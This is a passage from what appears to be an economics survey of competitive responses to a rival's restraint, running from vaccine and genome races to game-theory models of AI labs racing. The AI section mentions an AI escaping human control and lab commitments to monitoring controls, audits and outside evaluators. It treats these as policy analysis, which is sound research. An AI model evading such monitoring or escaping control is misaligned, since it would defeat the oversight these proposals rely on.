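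The vaccine race shows the same pattern if copying is immediate and free. Two private firms each work at 0.167. When one becomes public, it works at 0.203 and its private rival at 0.152, while welfare stays at about 0.797. The private firm leaves more of the work to the public firm because it gets the full prize whichever firm finds the vaccine.

Naseem connects the two models by letting the private firm keep a share of the prize when the public firm wins. When the public firm speeds up, the private firm also speeds up if its share is zero, but slows down if it keeps the whole prize. In his numerical example, the private firm's response reverses at a share of about 89 percent, compared with 73 percent in the vaccine race.

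He then supposes that a firm must do its own research before it can copy. If the ability to copy grows with effort in the same way as the chance of discovery, the private firm speeds up in response to the public firm, even when the public firm's results are free to copy. It does so to avoid losing, and because more research makes it better at using what the public firm finds.

Much of the public firm's restraint in research comes from the race itself. Basak and Wang model a public and a private firm that each do research to lower their own production costs, with no single prize to win. When their products are substitutes, the public firm does more research than the private firm, whether they compete on price or quantity.

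### Harm concern

How much a harm-minded firm slows down depends on what it thinks causes the harm. Suppose a chemical company believes that the pesticide it is racing to invent will do damage worth 0.5, whoever invents it. This belief lowers both W and L by 0.5, so it is consumer concern with the sign reversed. The company slows only from 0.682 to 0.663, because its rival will probably invent the pesticide soon anyway, so slowing down can delay the damage only slightly. The rival slows to 0.678. Openly leaving the race would delay the invention far more, by almost three years on average, because the rival would then be alone and would work at 0.270.

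If haste causes the damage, as it would with hurried vaccine trials, a firm has more reason to slow down. The harm-minded firm in the first table counts damage of ½x² a year from its own haste. This doubles its cost of speed, so it slows from 0.682 to 0.385.

A firm that also counted the damage from its rival's haste would slow down less, to 0.477, because winning would end the rival's dangerous trials as well as its own. In the quantity example, the rival's damage did not affect the firm's choice because there was no race to end.

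### When a rival copies restraint

In the race where firms have running costs and the loser gets nothing, the rival slows by about 0.3 units for every unit by which the harm-minded firm slows. When the harm-minded firm slows to 0.385, the rival slows from 0.682 to 0.594, and the average wait for the vaccine rises from under nine months to just over twelve.

A mild harm concern raises the profit of the firm that has it, as it does under price competition. Firm 1's profit peaks at 0.320, up from 0.318, when the concern adds 17 percent to its cost of speed. If the concern adds more than about 40 percent, the firm earns less than it would with no concern. The rival always gains more than firm 1, because it faces a slower opponent and wins more often. When the concern doubles firm 1's cost of speed, the rival wins 61 percent of the time.

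Copying like this is less likely if firms pay for their research in advance. With two firms, when firm 1 slows from 0.499 to 0.344, firm 2 barely reacts, going from 0.499 to 0.497. With five firms, restraint is easier to exploit. Each starts at 0.396, and if one slows to 0.229 out of harm concern, the other four each speed up to 0.410, together replacing about a third of the effort it gave up.

The rival also speeds up if the loser can copy the discovery freely. In the race with running costs, both firms then start at an effort of 0.167. If harm concern makes firm 1 slow to 0.083, the rival speeds up to 0.210, replacing about half of the lost effort. Firm 1's profit rises from 0.833 to 0.844 because it still gets the vaccine and does less of the work, while the rival's profit falls to 0.790, so the rival is not exploiting firm 1.

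For this reason, Ulph and Winters warn that to judge a policy, one must know whether a firm gains or loses when its rival speeds up, as well as the slope of the firm's reaction curve. Their example is a firm far behind its competitor in a market where research spills over. If spillovers are at half strength, the profits behind the laggard's competitive threat fall by half, but those behind its profit incentive fall by only a third. The laggard therefore eases off when the leader speeds up, and it gains from the leader's research. The leader, which has a monopoly to lose, still works harder when the laggard speeds up. A subsidy that speeds up the laggard now helps the laggard's country, because the leader's extra effort produces research that the laggard can use.

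## Do real firms and experimental subjects react as the theory says?

When one firm raises its output soon after its rival does, both are often responding to the same news, though the second firm seems to be fighting back. Suppose that buyers in the earlier quantity example (γ = 0.8) become willing to pay 10 percent more. Both firms then raise their output from 0.357 to 0.393, even though, if nothing else changed, each would cut its output by 0.4 units for every unit the other added. To test the theory, an observer has to separate each firm's reaction to its rival from its response to the news.

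### Measuring a reaction

The obvious method is to plot one firm's output against the other's and fit a line. Let s be the true slope of both reaction functions. Suppose that shocks of equal size also move each firm's output, and that the two firms' shocks have a correlation of ρ (rho). The fitted line then has a slope of

(2s + (1 + s²)ρ) / (1 + s² + 2sρ)

In the quantity example, s is −0.4. If the shocks are unrelated, the fitted slope is −0.69, which exaggerates the retreat because each firm is also reacting to the other's reaction. If ρ is 0.69, the fitted line is flat. If ρ is 0.9, the slope is +0.55, and the observer sees strong escalation even though the firms retreat.

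A safer method is to look for a change that directly affects only one firm. If a government pays firm 1 a subsidy of 0.05 per unit, firm 1 sells 0.030 more and firm 2 sells 0.012 less. Dividing the second change by the first gives −0.4, the true slope. A factory fire or a new owner with social convictions could serve the same purpose if it has no direct effect on the rival.

A third method estimates the cross-partial derivative itself, by testing whether a firm gains more or less from extra sales when its rivals sell more. *Compensation Disclosures and the Weaponization of Executive Pay* (Bloomfield, 2018) uses a version that Simi Kedia developed for quarterly accounts. If demand is linear and the cost per unit is constant, common shocks can distort the size of this estimate but not its sign. However, the method uses sales to measure aggressiveness, and sales change for many other reasons.

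### Research spending

Sundaram, John and John (1996), in *An empirical analysis of strategic competition and firm values*, introduced an earlier measure of this kind, the correlation between a firm's profit on additional sales and changes in its competitors' sales. A negative value indicates strategic substitutes and a positive one strategic complements. They applied it to American firms that announced changes in R&D spending between 1985 and 1991. The announcing firm's share price did better when the increase in spending was larger, and worse when the firm's value on the measure was higher. Investors thus valued R&D more highly in markets where rivals should back off, as Fudenberg and Tirole's rule implies for a tough commitment. But share prices reflect what investors expected, and competitors may have reacted differently.

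Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, followed a panel of American firms from 1981 to 2001 to see how firms' research budgets respond to other firms' R&D. They distinguished closeness in technology from closeness in the product market. Apple, IBM, Intel and Motorola worked on similar technology, but Apple competed with IBM in computers while Intel competed with Motorola in semiconductors. For each firm, the study calculated two sums of other firms' R&D, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in the product market. To deal with common shocks, it used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others.

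They found some evidence that firms do more R&D when their product-market rivals do, so research is on average a strategic complement. This evidence was weaker than their evidence for the two spillovers, the knowledge firms gain from others' research and the business they lose to it. The knowledge gain was much larger than the loss of business, and the gross social return to R&D was at least twice the private return. Escalation in research is therefore less wasteful than in the vaccine race, where a second firm's work only duplicated the first's.

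An average over many industries can hide opposite reactions. In *Technological Spillovers, Product Market Rivalry and R&D Investment*, Grebel and Nesta (2017) derive four environments, defined by how closely firms compete and how easily knowledge spreads. The sign of the reaction differs among these environments, and their data on the world's largest manufacturers fit the predictions.

Drug discovery looks like a patent race, but *Racing To Invest?* finds that drug companies' investments in the same research program are only very weakly correlated. This is hard to interpret because a new scientific opening should attract every company, creating a positive correlation even if none of them watched the others. The weak correlation could mean that companies ignore each other, or that they retreat from crowded fields, which offsets the effect of the shared opportunity. It also fits the race models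 in which nearly equal firms react very little to each other.

### When pay contracts became public

Paying a manager partly for revenue commits a firm to higher output, much as consumer concern does. In 2006 American regulators began requiring listed companies to explain in detail what their executives' pay depended on. Bloomfield used this rule to test whether firms adopt such contracts to influence their rivals. The sample covers 866 firms from 2002 to 2009.

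Before the disclosure rule, about 15 percent of firms in industries with strategic substitutes tied their chief executive's pay to revenue. In the first year of disclosure, roughly another 10 percent began doing so. More than 15 percent of firms with above-median market shares made this change, compared with less than 7 percent of the rest. Large firms have more influence on their rivals, so they should gain more from a visible commitment. Firms made the change when the rule first applied to them, which was 2006 for those whose financial year ended in December and 2007 for the others, so a shock common to all firms is an unlikely explanation. Bloomfield found no similar shift in industries with strategic complements.

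A firm's production costs rose by about 5 percent relative to its assets when it adopted revenue-based pay. Rivals also seem to have reacted. In industries with strategic substitutes, a firm's production costs fell by 2.6 percent when its rivals' use of disclosed revenue-based pay rose by one standard deviation. Undisclosed contracts had no such effect.

This second result is less secure than the first. A rival's price cut would also take sales from a firm and lower its production costs, as the earlier price example showed. Bloomfield replies that this loss of customers should occur whether or not the rival's contract is public. But the years of disclosure included the financial crisis, and the comparison does not control for slumps specific to one industry. The published version, *Compensation disclosures and strategic commitment* (Bloomfield, 2021), also reports that production spending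 rose and margins fell after the rule, as would happen in the prisoner's dilemma between consumer-minded firms.

### Owners and managers in the laboratory

In an experiment, the researcher sets the slope of the reaction function and there are no common shocks. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had 72 students in Berlin play owners and managers in markets where two firms competed in quantities. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded only profit and one that added a sales bonus. Everyone saw the contracts before the managers chose their output.

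The theory predicts that both owners will choose the bonus. If only one manager has a bonus, it predicts that this manager will produce 28 units and the other will cut output from 20 units to 16. The table compares these predictions with the results for three groups. Subjects in one group kept the same opponent for 15 "years," with four output decisions a year. Subjects in the other two groups faced a new opponent each year, and one of these groups made only one output decision a year.

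| | Predicted | Same opponent | New opponents, four decisions a year | New opponents, one decision a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Owners who chose the bonus** | 100% | 18% | 16% | 27% |
| **Output without a bonus, against a manager without one** | 20 | 18.7 | 18.5 | 21.1 |
| **Output without a bonus, against a manager with one** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |
| **Output with a bonus, against a manager without one** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |

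In the first two groups, managers without a bonus escalated when they faced an aggressive opponent. In the third, they retreated by half a unit instead of four. With a fixed opponent, an owner who alone chose the bonus earned 293 points on average, whereas the theory predicted about 448. Given how managers behaved, owners did better with the profit-only contract whatever the other owner chose, and most of them chose it. Huck and colleagues attribute the managers' behavior to a dislike of ending up worse off than the opponent. A rival that resents a consumer-minded firm's aggression may therefore refuse to retreat even when retreating would be more profitable.

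In *Strategic delegation in experimental duopolies with endogenous incentive contracts*, managers' output did not respond to their own contracts either. A later experiment, *Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019), supported the theory more. In it, 180 subjects played Miller and Pazgal's game, in which owners decide how much weight their managers put on the rival's profit. With strategic substitutes, the predicted weight is −0.29 per unit of the firm's own profit, and owners chose about −0.28. Managers still punished aggressive opponents, but not enough to make aggression a bad choice.

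With strategic complements, owners should in theory have made their managers generous, with a weight of +0.67, but they chose about −0.16. Managers in this treatment already behaved more cooperatively than their pay gave them reason to, and Potters and Yang calculate that mildly competitive incentives were therefore the best choice. A firm that adopts harm concern to soften price competition may gain less than the theory predicts, because its rivals already compete somewhat less aggressively than their incentives imply.

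### How subjects respond to restraint

Potters and Suetens (2009) studied the same question without managers in *Cooperation in experimental games of strategic complements and substitutes*. They put 110 students in fixed pairs for 30 paid rounds, in which each student picked a number from 0 to 28. If both played selfishly, they would pick 14 and earn 27.71 points each, while full cooperation would earn them 41.94 each. The games differed only in whether the slope of a student's best response to the partner's number was +0.3 or −0.3, and in whether a higher number helped or hurt the partner.

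On a scale where 0 is selfish play and 1 is full cooperation, pairs averaged 0.45 with strategic complements and 0.20 with strategic substitutes. The same number of pairs reached stable cooperation in each treatment, but they took about 7 rounds with complements and 14 with substitutes.

When a partner moved by one unit, a self-interested student would have moved by 0.3 in the same direction with complements and by 0.3 in the opposite direction with substitutes. Students actually moved by about 0.31 with complements and 0.14 with substitutes, both in the same direction as their partner. They therefore tended to respond to restraint with restraint, even when exploiting it would have earned them more immediately. This tendency came mostly from pairs that ended up cooperating. In the other pairs, the response with substitutes was close to zero.

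The prospect of future rounds explains part of this restraint. In the last round, average cooperation fell to −0.26 with substitutes, more aggressive than ordinary selfish play, but only to 0.12 with complements. The result also depends on the students knowing when the game would end. In *Cooperation in infinitely repeated games of strategic complements and substitutes*, Mermer, Müller and Suetens (2021) removed the fixed ending and found that first-round choices were more cooperative with substitutes, where cooperating carries less risk, than with complements. As play continued, subjects followed a partner's cooperative moves more readily with complements, and the difference disappeared.

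### Unequal contests

Experiments on contests usually give subjects some money and let them buy tickets for a prize. *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments* (Sheremeta, 2013) reports that in the median of 30 experiments, subjects spent 72 percent more than predicted. If the two newspapers in the lottery contest overspent by that much, each would spend 0.43 instead of 0.25 and expect to earn 0.07 instead of 0.25. A newspaper that wanted only profit would cut its spending to about 0.23 if its opponent spent 0.43. Subjects often don't make that cut, perhaps because they enjoy winning for its own sake, which is a kind of winner concern.

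Despite this excess, Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) conclude in their survey that most experiments support the discouragement effect, in which people try less hard when contestants are unequal. The experiments on multi-stage races mentioned earlier support it only in part, since leaders did not outspend followers who were still close.

Professional golf offers a test with larger prizes. In *Quitters Never Win*, Brown (2011) found that skilled players scored about 0.2 strokes worse in the first round, and 0.8 strokes worse over a tournament, when Tiger Woods was playing. Connolly and Rendleman reexamined the data and found no reliable effect, so the evidence for discouragement is stronger in the laboratory than in golf.

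### The race for the human genome

In 1990, publicly funded laboratories began the Human Genome Project, planning to sequence human DNA by 2005 for about $3 billion. From 1996, the main laboratories released new sequence within a day so that anyone could use it. In May 1998, the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the work in three years at a fraction of the cost and sell access to its database.

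| Date | Who moved | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| **May 1998** | Celera's founders | They announced a sequence by 2001. |
| **Days later** | The Wellcome Trust, a British charity | It added £110 million to its funding for the Sanger Centre, which would now sequence a third of the genome. |
| **October 1998** | The public project | It moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by the end of 2001. |
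| **March 1999** | The public project | It moved the draft forward again, to spring 2000, and the US government gave three laboratories $81.6 million. |
| **By June 2000** | Celera | It read the genome about 5 times over instead of the planned 10, and filled in with public data. |

The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished its sequence in April 2003.

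The public Human Genome Project increased its efforts after Celera, a private rival, entered the race. Its leaders feared that one company would control the data, so they cared who won, and the project behaved as if it had winner concern. If it had cared only about getting the sequence soon, it could have let Celera do part of the work, like the charity in the vaccine race.

Other causes also helped speed up the public project. The Sanger Centre had already applied for more money before Celera's announcement, and the public project's plan was due for renewal in 1998. Perkin-Elmer's new sequencing machine also made the work faster, and the company supplied it to Celera and sold it to the public laboratories. The machine was therefore a common shock, which can look like escalation. The extra public money arrived so soon after Celera's moves that rivalry probably explains much of the change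 in timetable, but nobody can say how much.

The case is weaker evidence of how a profit-seeking firm reacts to a rival's social mission. The public project was eight years old when Celera entered, so its mission had not deterred entry, and there is no genome race between Celera and an ordinary company to compare with this one. Celera later did less of its own sequencing than it had planned, perhaps because it was retreating from a faster rival, or perhaps to save money, since the public data were free.

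### When rivals see the commitment through noise

All the models in earlier sections assume that rivals see a firm's social concern clearly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) showed that even a slight error in what rivals see can remove the benefit of moving first. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) illustrates the argument with a small game. A leader chooses high or moderate output, and a follower then chooses low or high output. Each cell gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

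| | Follower chooses low output | Follower chooses high output |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses high output** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader chooses moderate output** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice, the leader picks high output, the follower produces less and the leader earns 4.80. Suppose instead that the follower gets a report of the choice that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose high output, it treats a report of moderate output as an error and ignores it. But then the leader would do better by choosing moderate output and earning 6.40, so the follower's certainty was mistaken. In the only stable outcome where neither side randomizes, the leader chooses moderate output, the follower chooses high output and the leader earns 3.20.

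Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. When the noise is small, there is always another equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome. In the example, the leader chooses high output 99 percent of the time. A report of moderate output is then as likely to be true as false, so the follower can't dismiss it and sometimes responds with high output, which removes the leader's gain from switching to moderate output.

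Bagwell's result also depends on the follower being sure of the leader's choice before any report arrives. If the leader makes the wrong choice by accident 5 percent of the time, a report of moderate output is true about 84 percent of the time, so the follower acts on it and the commitment regains its value. Rivals of a mission-driven firm usually face this kind of uncertainty because they don't know in advance how strongly its owners hold their convictions.

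Huck and Müller tested the game on 142 subjects. The leader's preferred outcome occurred in 69 percent of plays with perfect observation and 74 percent with 1 percent noise. With 10 percent noise, it occurred in 47 percent of plays over five rounds and 61 percent in a separate session of ten rounds. Followers who received a report of high output chose high output themselves in only 16 of 212 cases. They mostly believed the reports, and leaders learned to rely on this.

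A rival can also pay for better information about a competitor, for instance by hiring that firm's former employees. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) shows that when the second mover in a contest can buy a more precise signal, there is an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

Noise is thus a smaller threat to a social mission than Bagwell's result suggests, but rivals' disbelief may be a larger one. Bloomfield cites evidence that before 2006 companies routinely departed from pay plans they had chosen to disclose, and argues that rivals had little reason to trust those disclosures. Similarly, rivals who can see a firm's charter clearly have little reason to believe it if the firm can ignore it.

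### When a mission changes the rival's own position

Even a mission that rivals see and believe may not produce the predicted response. The simple rule assumes that a commitment reaches the rival only through the firm's later output or price. von Ungern-Sternberg (1999), in *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, objects that commitments such as advertising or R&D often shift the rival's reaction function directly. The rival's response then has two parts:

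da₂/dk = (slope × da₁/dk) + direct shift

The distinction between strategic substitutes and complements determines only the sign of the first part.

In the quantity example, firm 1 gained from a consumer concern of θ = 0.2 because firm 2 cut its output. Suppose firm 1's mission also convinces buyers that this kind of product is safe, so that the most anyone will pay for firm 2's version rises from 1 to 1.057. Firm 2 then doesn't cut its output, and firm 1 earns 0.122, less than the 0.128 it would earn with no concern. If demand shifts more, firm 2 expands its output, even though outputs are still strategic substitutes.

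A mission to share knowledge can have the same effect by lowering the rival's costs. The Human Genome Project released its data daily, which gave Celera sequence it would otherwise have had to produce itself. This openness made it cheaper for Celera to stay in the race, however fast the public laboratories worked.

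## What do models of AI races say about one lab's restraint or aggression?

In the vaccine race, hurried trials could harm patients but not the rival company. In models of AI races, the competitors usually share the danger, since an AI that escaped human control could ruin every lab, including those that didn't build it. So even a lab that cares only about profit has a reason to be careful. But the models differ on whether it becomes more careful when another lab does.

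*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is the best-known early model. Each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed, and a disaster caused by the winner's AI leaves everyone with nothing. The value of coming first can lead teams to neglect safety, and they neglect it more if they also dislike seeing a rival win (a form of winner concern).

### A race over arrival dates

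*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each lab chooses what share of its compute (chips, data centers and electricity) goes to making its AI more capable. Five percent goes to safety research, and customers use the rest. The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that outperforms human experts in every field. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner but has less time to learn how to keep its models safe.

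If no catastrophe occurs, each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. With three labs that finish at dates T₁, T₂ and T₃, lab 1 wins the prize with probability

p₁ = e^(−κT₁) / (e^(−κT₁) + e^(−κT₂) + e^(−κT₃))

where κ (kappa) measures how much a head start matters. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of 33. A catastrophe at any lab destroys B and Π for all of them. Lab 1 therefore maximizes

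(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for delay) × (B + Πp₁)

Gan expresses the danger as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Three labs acting together would accept a month's delay if it lowered H by 0.0025, enough to offset a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month. In Gan's main scenario, a lab racing against two others would accept the same delay only if it lowered H by 0.083, or 33 times as much. The racing lab needs a larger reduction because it ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other two, and because waiting would reduce its chance of winning the prize.

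### When rivals follow a small slowdown

Suppose that one lab commits to going slightly slower. The shared risk does not determine how the others respond, because each lab's research adds the same amount to H however fast the others go. (The harm-minded firm in the quantity example took its rival's damage as given for a similar reason.) The response depends on the prize. By finishing a month sooner, a lab raises its expected payoff by a proportion of

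κΠp(1 − p) / (B + Πp)

before discounting and risk. When one lab slows down, p rises for the others, which has two effects. If p is below one half, a head start now changes a lab's chance of winning by more, which encourages it to speed up. But the lab also expects to own more at the end, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe, which encourages it to slow down.

For example, suppose three labs are level and one slows down until the other two each have a 40 percent chance of winning. If the prize is worth the same as B, their gain from finishing a month sooner rises from 1.25 to 1.29 percent, so they speed up. If the prize is worth ten times B, the gain falls from 3.8 to 3.6 percent, and they slow down too.

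For N level labs, Gan shows that the others follow a small act of restraint only if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and that they speed up if Π/B is below this threshold. The last column of the table restates the threshold as a share of everything the labs could own at the end, Π + NB.

| Number of labs | Prize needed, as a multiple of B | Prize needed, as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | more than 0 | more than 0% |
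| **3** | more than 3 | more than 50% |
| **4** | more than 8 | more than 67% |
| **5** | more than 15 | more than 75% |

With two labs, each already has an even chance of winning, so a small change in p hardly affects how much a head start matters. Only the second effect remains, and the rival always slows down. As the number of labs grows, rivals slow down only if the prize dominates the industry. A larger prize also makes every lab race harder, so rivals are most likely to copy restraint in the markets where labs have the most reason to hurry.

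### One lab slows down in a three-lab race

Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize of exactly 3B, so the other labs don't respond when one lab slows down very slightly. They do respond to a large slowdown, because their chances of winning rise well above a third and the second effect then outweighs the first.

The table shows what happens if lab 1 cuts its research to 0.06 percent of compute, the share that would be best for the three labs together. The payoffs, calculated from Gan's numbers, are multiples of B.

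| | Research share of lab 1 | Research share of labs 2 and 3 | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff of lab 1 | Payoff of each other lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All three race** | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| **Only lab 1 slows down** | 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 0.38 | 1.0 |
| **A rule binds all three** | 0.06% | 0.06% | 6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Lab 1's restraint achieves 27 percent of the reduction in risk that a rule for everyone would. Most of this comes from lab 1's own cut, since the risk would have fallen to 61 percent even if the other two had stayed at 50 percent. Their response accounts for only about 4 of the 18 points. Lab 1's chance of winning the prize drops to about 1 percent, while its rivals' payoffs double. As with harm concern under quantity competition, each lab loses by adopting restraint alone, though all would gain by adopting it together. The results are similar if lab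 1 is more moderate and cuts its research to 10 percent. The others then slow to 46 percent and the risk falls to 68 percent, achieving 30 percent of the reduction that the same limit would if it bound everyone.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan says they are not estimates. The 75 percent risk and the 18-month length of a full-speed race come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that racing labs put half of their compute into research, then chooses the κ that makes this their best choice. In a second version, the risk at full speed is 25 percent and a common rule would lower it to 4 percent, so there is much less to gain. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, impatience and disregard for each other's losses would lead labs to put more than half of their compute into research even without a prize, so the model can no longer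 fit the assumed race. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, though for AI in general rather than for development at full speed.

If harm concern led every lab in the model to count the full hazard from its own research, instead of the one-third it counts when it considers only its own losses, all three would put 3.1 percent of their compute into research. The risk would fall from 75 to 33 percent, even though the labs would still be competing for the prize.

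### The White House Accord

The US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, with the heads of the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised to set up controls that monitor its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

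Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much by finishing sooner. Writing the same four promises into law would not change this incentive. A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, since any lab could gain by breaking it.

Audits could still lower the risk by getting labs to do more safety research, but the labs would undo part of the benefit by racing faster. If every lab in the scenario raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, each would also raise its research share from 50 to 75 percent, using all the compute it has. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, it would fall to 4 percent. Gan does not try to measure how well the audits would work.

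In the model, publishing all research findings immediately would slow the race as much as a common rule would. No lab could get ahead, so speed would no longer help a lab win the prize. But real labs publish late and keep some findings private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### Racing and pacing

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole race. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to "pace the frontier," meaning to slow down so that safety research could catch up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

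At any moment, each firm can choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). There is no finish line and no single prize. A firm's profit rises at rate α (alpha) with its own capability and falls at rate β (beta) with its rival's, where α is larger than β. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, below 1. There is no danger unless a firm gets ahead of safety research, in which case a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits.

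Two outcomes are of interest. Under racing, both firms always go at full speed. Under pacing, level firms advance together at speed g and stay safe. Let λ (lambda) be the hazard of disaster once a firm has got ahead of safety research. (In the full model the hazard can grow as firms get further ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant.) Two comparisons determine which outcomes can last:

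- **Racing together or pacing together.** Racing makes both firms' profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If λ is lower than this, racing pays better even when both firms do it, so they cannot sustain pacing.
- **Slowing down alone.** A firm that slows to speed g while its rival races on gives up growth of (1 − g)α. If λ is higher than this, a leading firm gains by slowing down anyway, so permanent racing by both is not an equilibrium.

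Between these two levels, both outcomes are equilibria. A firm does best to race if it expects its rival always to race, and to pace if it expects its rival to pace.

Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so that both outcomes are possible when λ is between 0.5 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two level firms value pacing at 0.40 and racing at 0.345 per unit of current profit. Now suppose one firm is slightly ahead, by 0.1 units of capability, and slows to speed g while its rival races until it catches up. If the rival then starts pacing too, slowing down is worth 0.370 to the leader. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has lost its head start and has to resume racing, so slowing down is worth only 0.340. Never slowing down is worth 0.345. The leader therefore gains from slowing down if it thinks the chance that its rival will join it is more than about one in six.

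The lagging rival races at first in both cases, so an observer who sees it race after the leader slows down cannot yet tell whether the leader's restraint has failed.

Restraint by the firm that is behind can do harm. Only the more capable firm creates danger in this model, so the laggard does not directly reduce the risk by slowing down. Slowing down does make the leader wait longer for the laggard to catch up, and in the example the leader is willing to wait only if its lead is below about 0.29. A laggard that cares about harm would do better to catch up first and then slow down.

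Higher risk, faster safety research and more patience all favor pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also note that firms that counted some of society's losses from a disaster would sustain pacing more easily and race in fewer circumstances. Concern about harm has much the same effect here as a higher λ.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can see its rival's models only after a fixed delay, when the rival releases them, a rival that secretly breaks the pace can build a lead before the firm reacts. With the numbers above and a constant hazard, pacing lasts if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time, which is long enough for a cheating firm to gain a lead of 0.30. Pacing lasts under any delay if λ is high enough to make a firm slow down alone, and fails even with full openness if λ is too low. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR,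 track their unreleased models.

### Speed against safety

In both models so far, restraint means going slower. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a limited budget to divide between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. Spending on safety means the firm reaches AGI later, but it lowers the risk that AGI leads to "doom," which would hit every firm.

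If the same industry budget is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects building AGI to leave it worse off than if nobody built it. Suppose AGI is worth 1 to the firm that builds it if doom is avoided, doom is worth −2 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 40 percent. A firm that builds AGI then expects 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built it. But if a rival builds it, the firm expects −0.8, so it prefers to win the race. The chemical company in the pesticide example barely slowed down for a similar reason.

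When each firm has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner. The extra resources make doom less likely when AGI arrives if there are fewer firms than the critical number, and more likely if there are more firms than that. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few labs.

According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, a firm that can convincingly commit to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. A government project that put safety first could have the same effect, much as the state-owned firm did in the patent race. Gan's model is less favorable to unilateral restraint, since rivals may speed up and the restrained lab loses most of its chance at the prize.

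### When a safety warning speeds up a rival

A lab can also act on its concern by warning others about a danger it has found. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had discovered serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders that they needed to fix their systems and also revealed to competitors that Anthropic had a model that could find such flaws.

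*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models two competing labs. Lab A privately finds evidence of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish it. If it does, defenders take precautions, which lower the risk of an accident that would hurt both labs. Lab B then chooses whether to keep to its schedule or start its next research effort early, which raises that risk. The warning doesn't state how advanced lab A is, but labs tend to find dangerous capabilities when they have made more progress, so publishing it suggests that lab A is further along.

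In the numerical example, 70 percent of labs that find such evidence are advanced, compared with 10 percent of those that don't. Lab B gains 10 by accelerating if lab A is advanced and nothing otherwise. Accelerating also reduces its payoff by 3, and by another 3 in expected accident losses once the danger is confirmed. Lab B is then willing to accelerate if it thinks lab A is at least 60 percent likely to be advanced.

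If lab B always accelerated after a warning, advanced labs, which have the most to lose, would mostly keep quiet. The remaining warnings would come mainly from less advanced labs, and accelerating in response to those is not worthwhile for lab B. In equilibrium, lab B accelerates just often enough that 60 percent of warnings come from advanced labs. This frequency depends on how much lab A gains by warning.

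| Lab A's benefit from warning | Chance that lab B accelerates after a warning | Change in accident probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| **0.75 (a lower accident risk and no other reward)** | 11% | −0.020 |
| **4 (with an outside reward of 3.25)** | 61% | −0.024 |
| **7 (with an outside reward of 6.25)** | 100% | +0.077 |
| **4, and lab A may also report confidentially** | 8% | −0.159 |

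The changes are small partly because warnings are rare. In the first row, lab A warns only to prevent an accident. Ding proves that such warnings always reduce the risk overall, even though they sometimes provoke lab B. Lab A would stay silent if it expected the provocation to do more damage than the precautions would prevent. This guarantee no longer holds if lab A also receives outside rewards for warning, such as publicity or a subsidy. A confidential channel helps because advanced labs can alert some defenders without alerting lab B.

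The result also holds only if lab B can still catch up. If lab A were too far ahead, news of its progress would discourage lab B instead. Ding does not claim that Anthropic's announcement sped up a competitor, and no one can tell from public records whether it did.

### An experiment on falling behind

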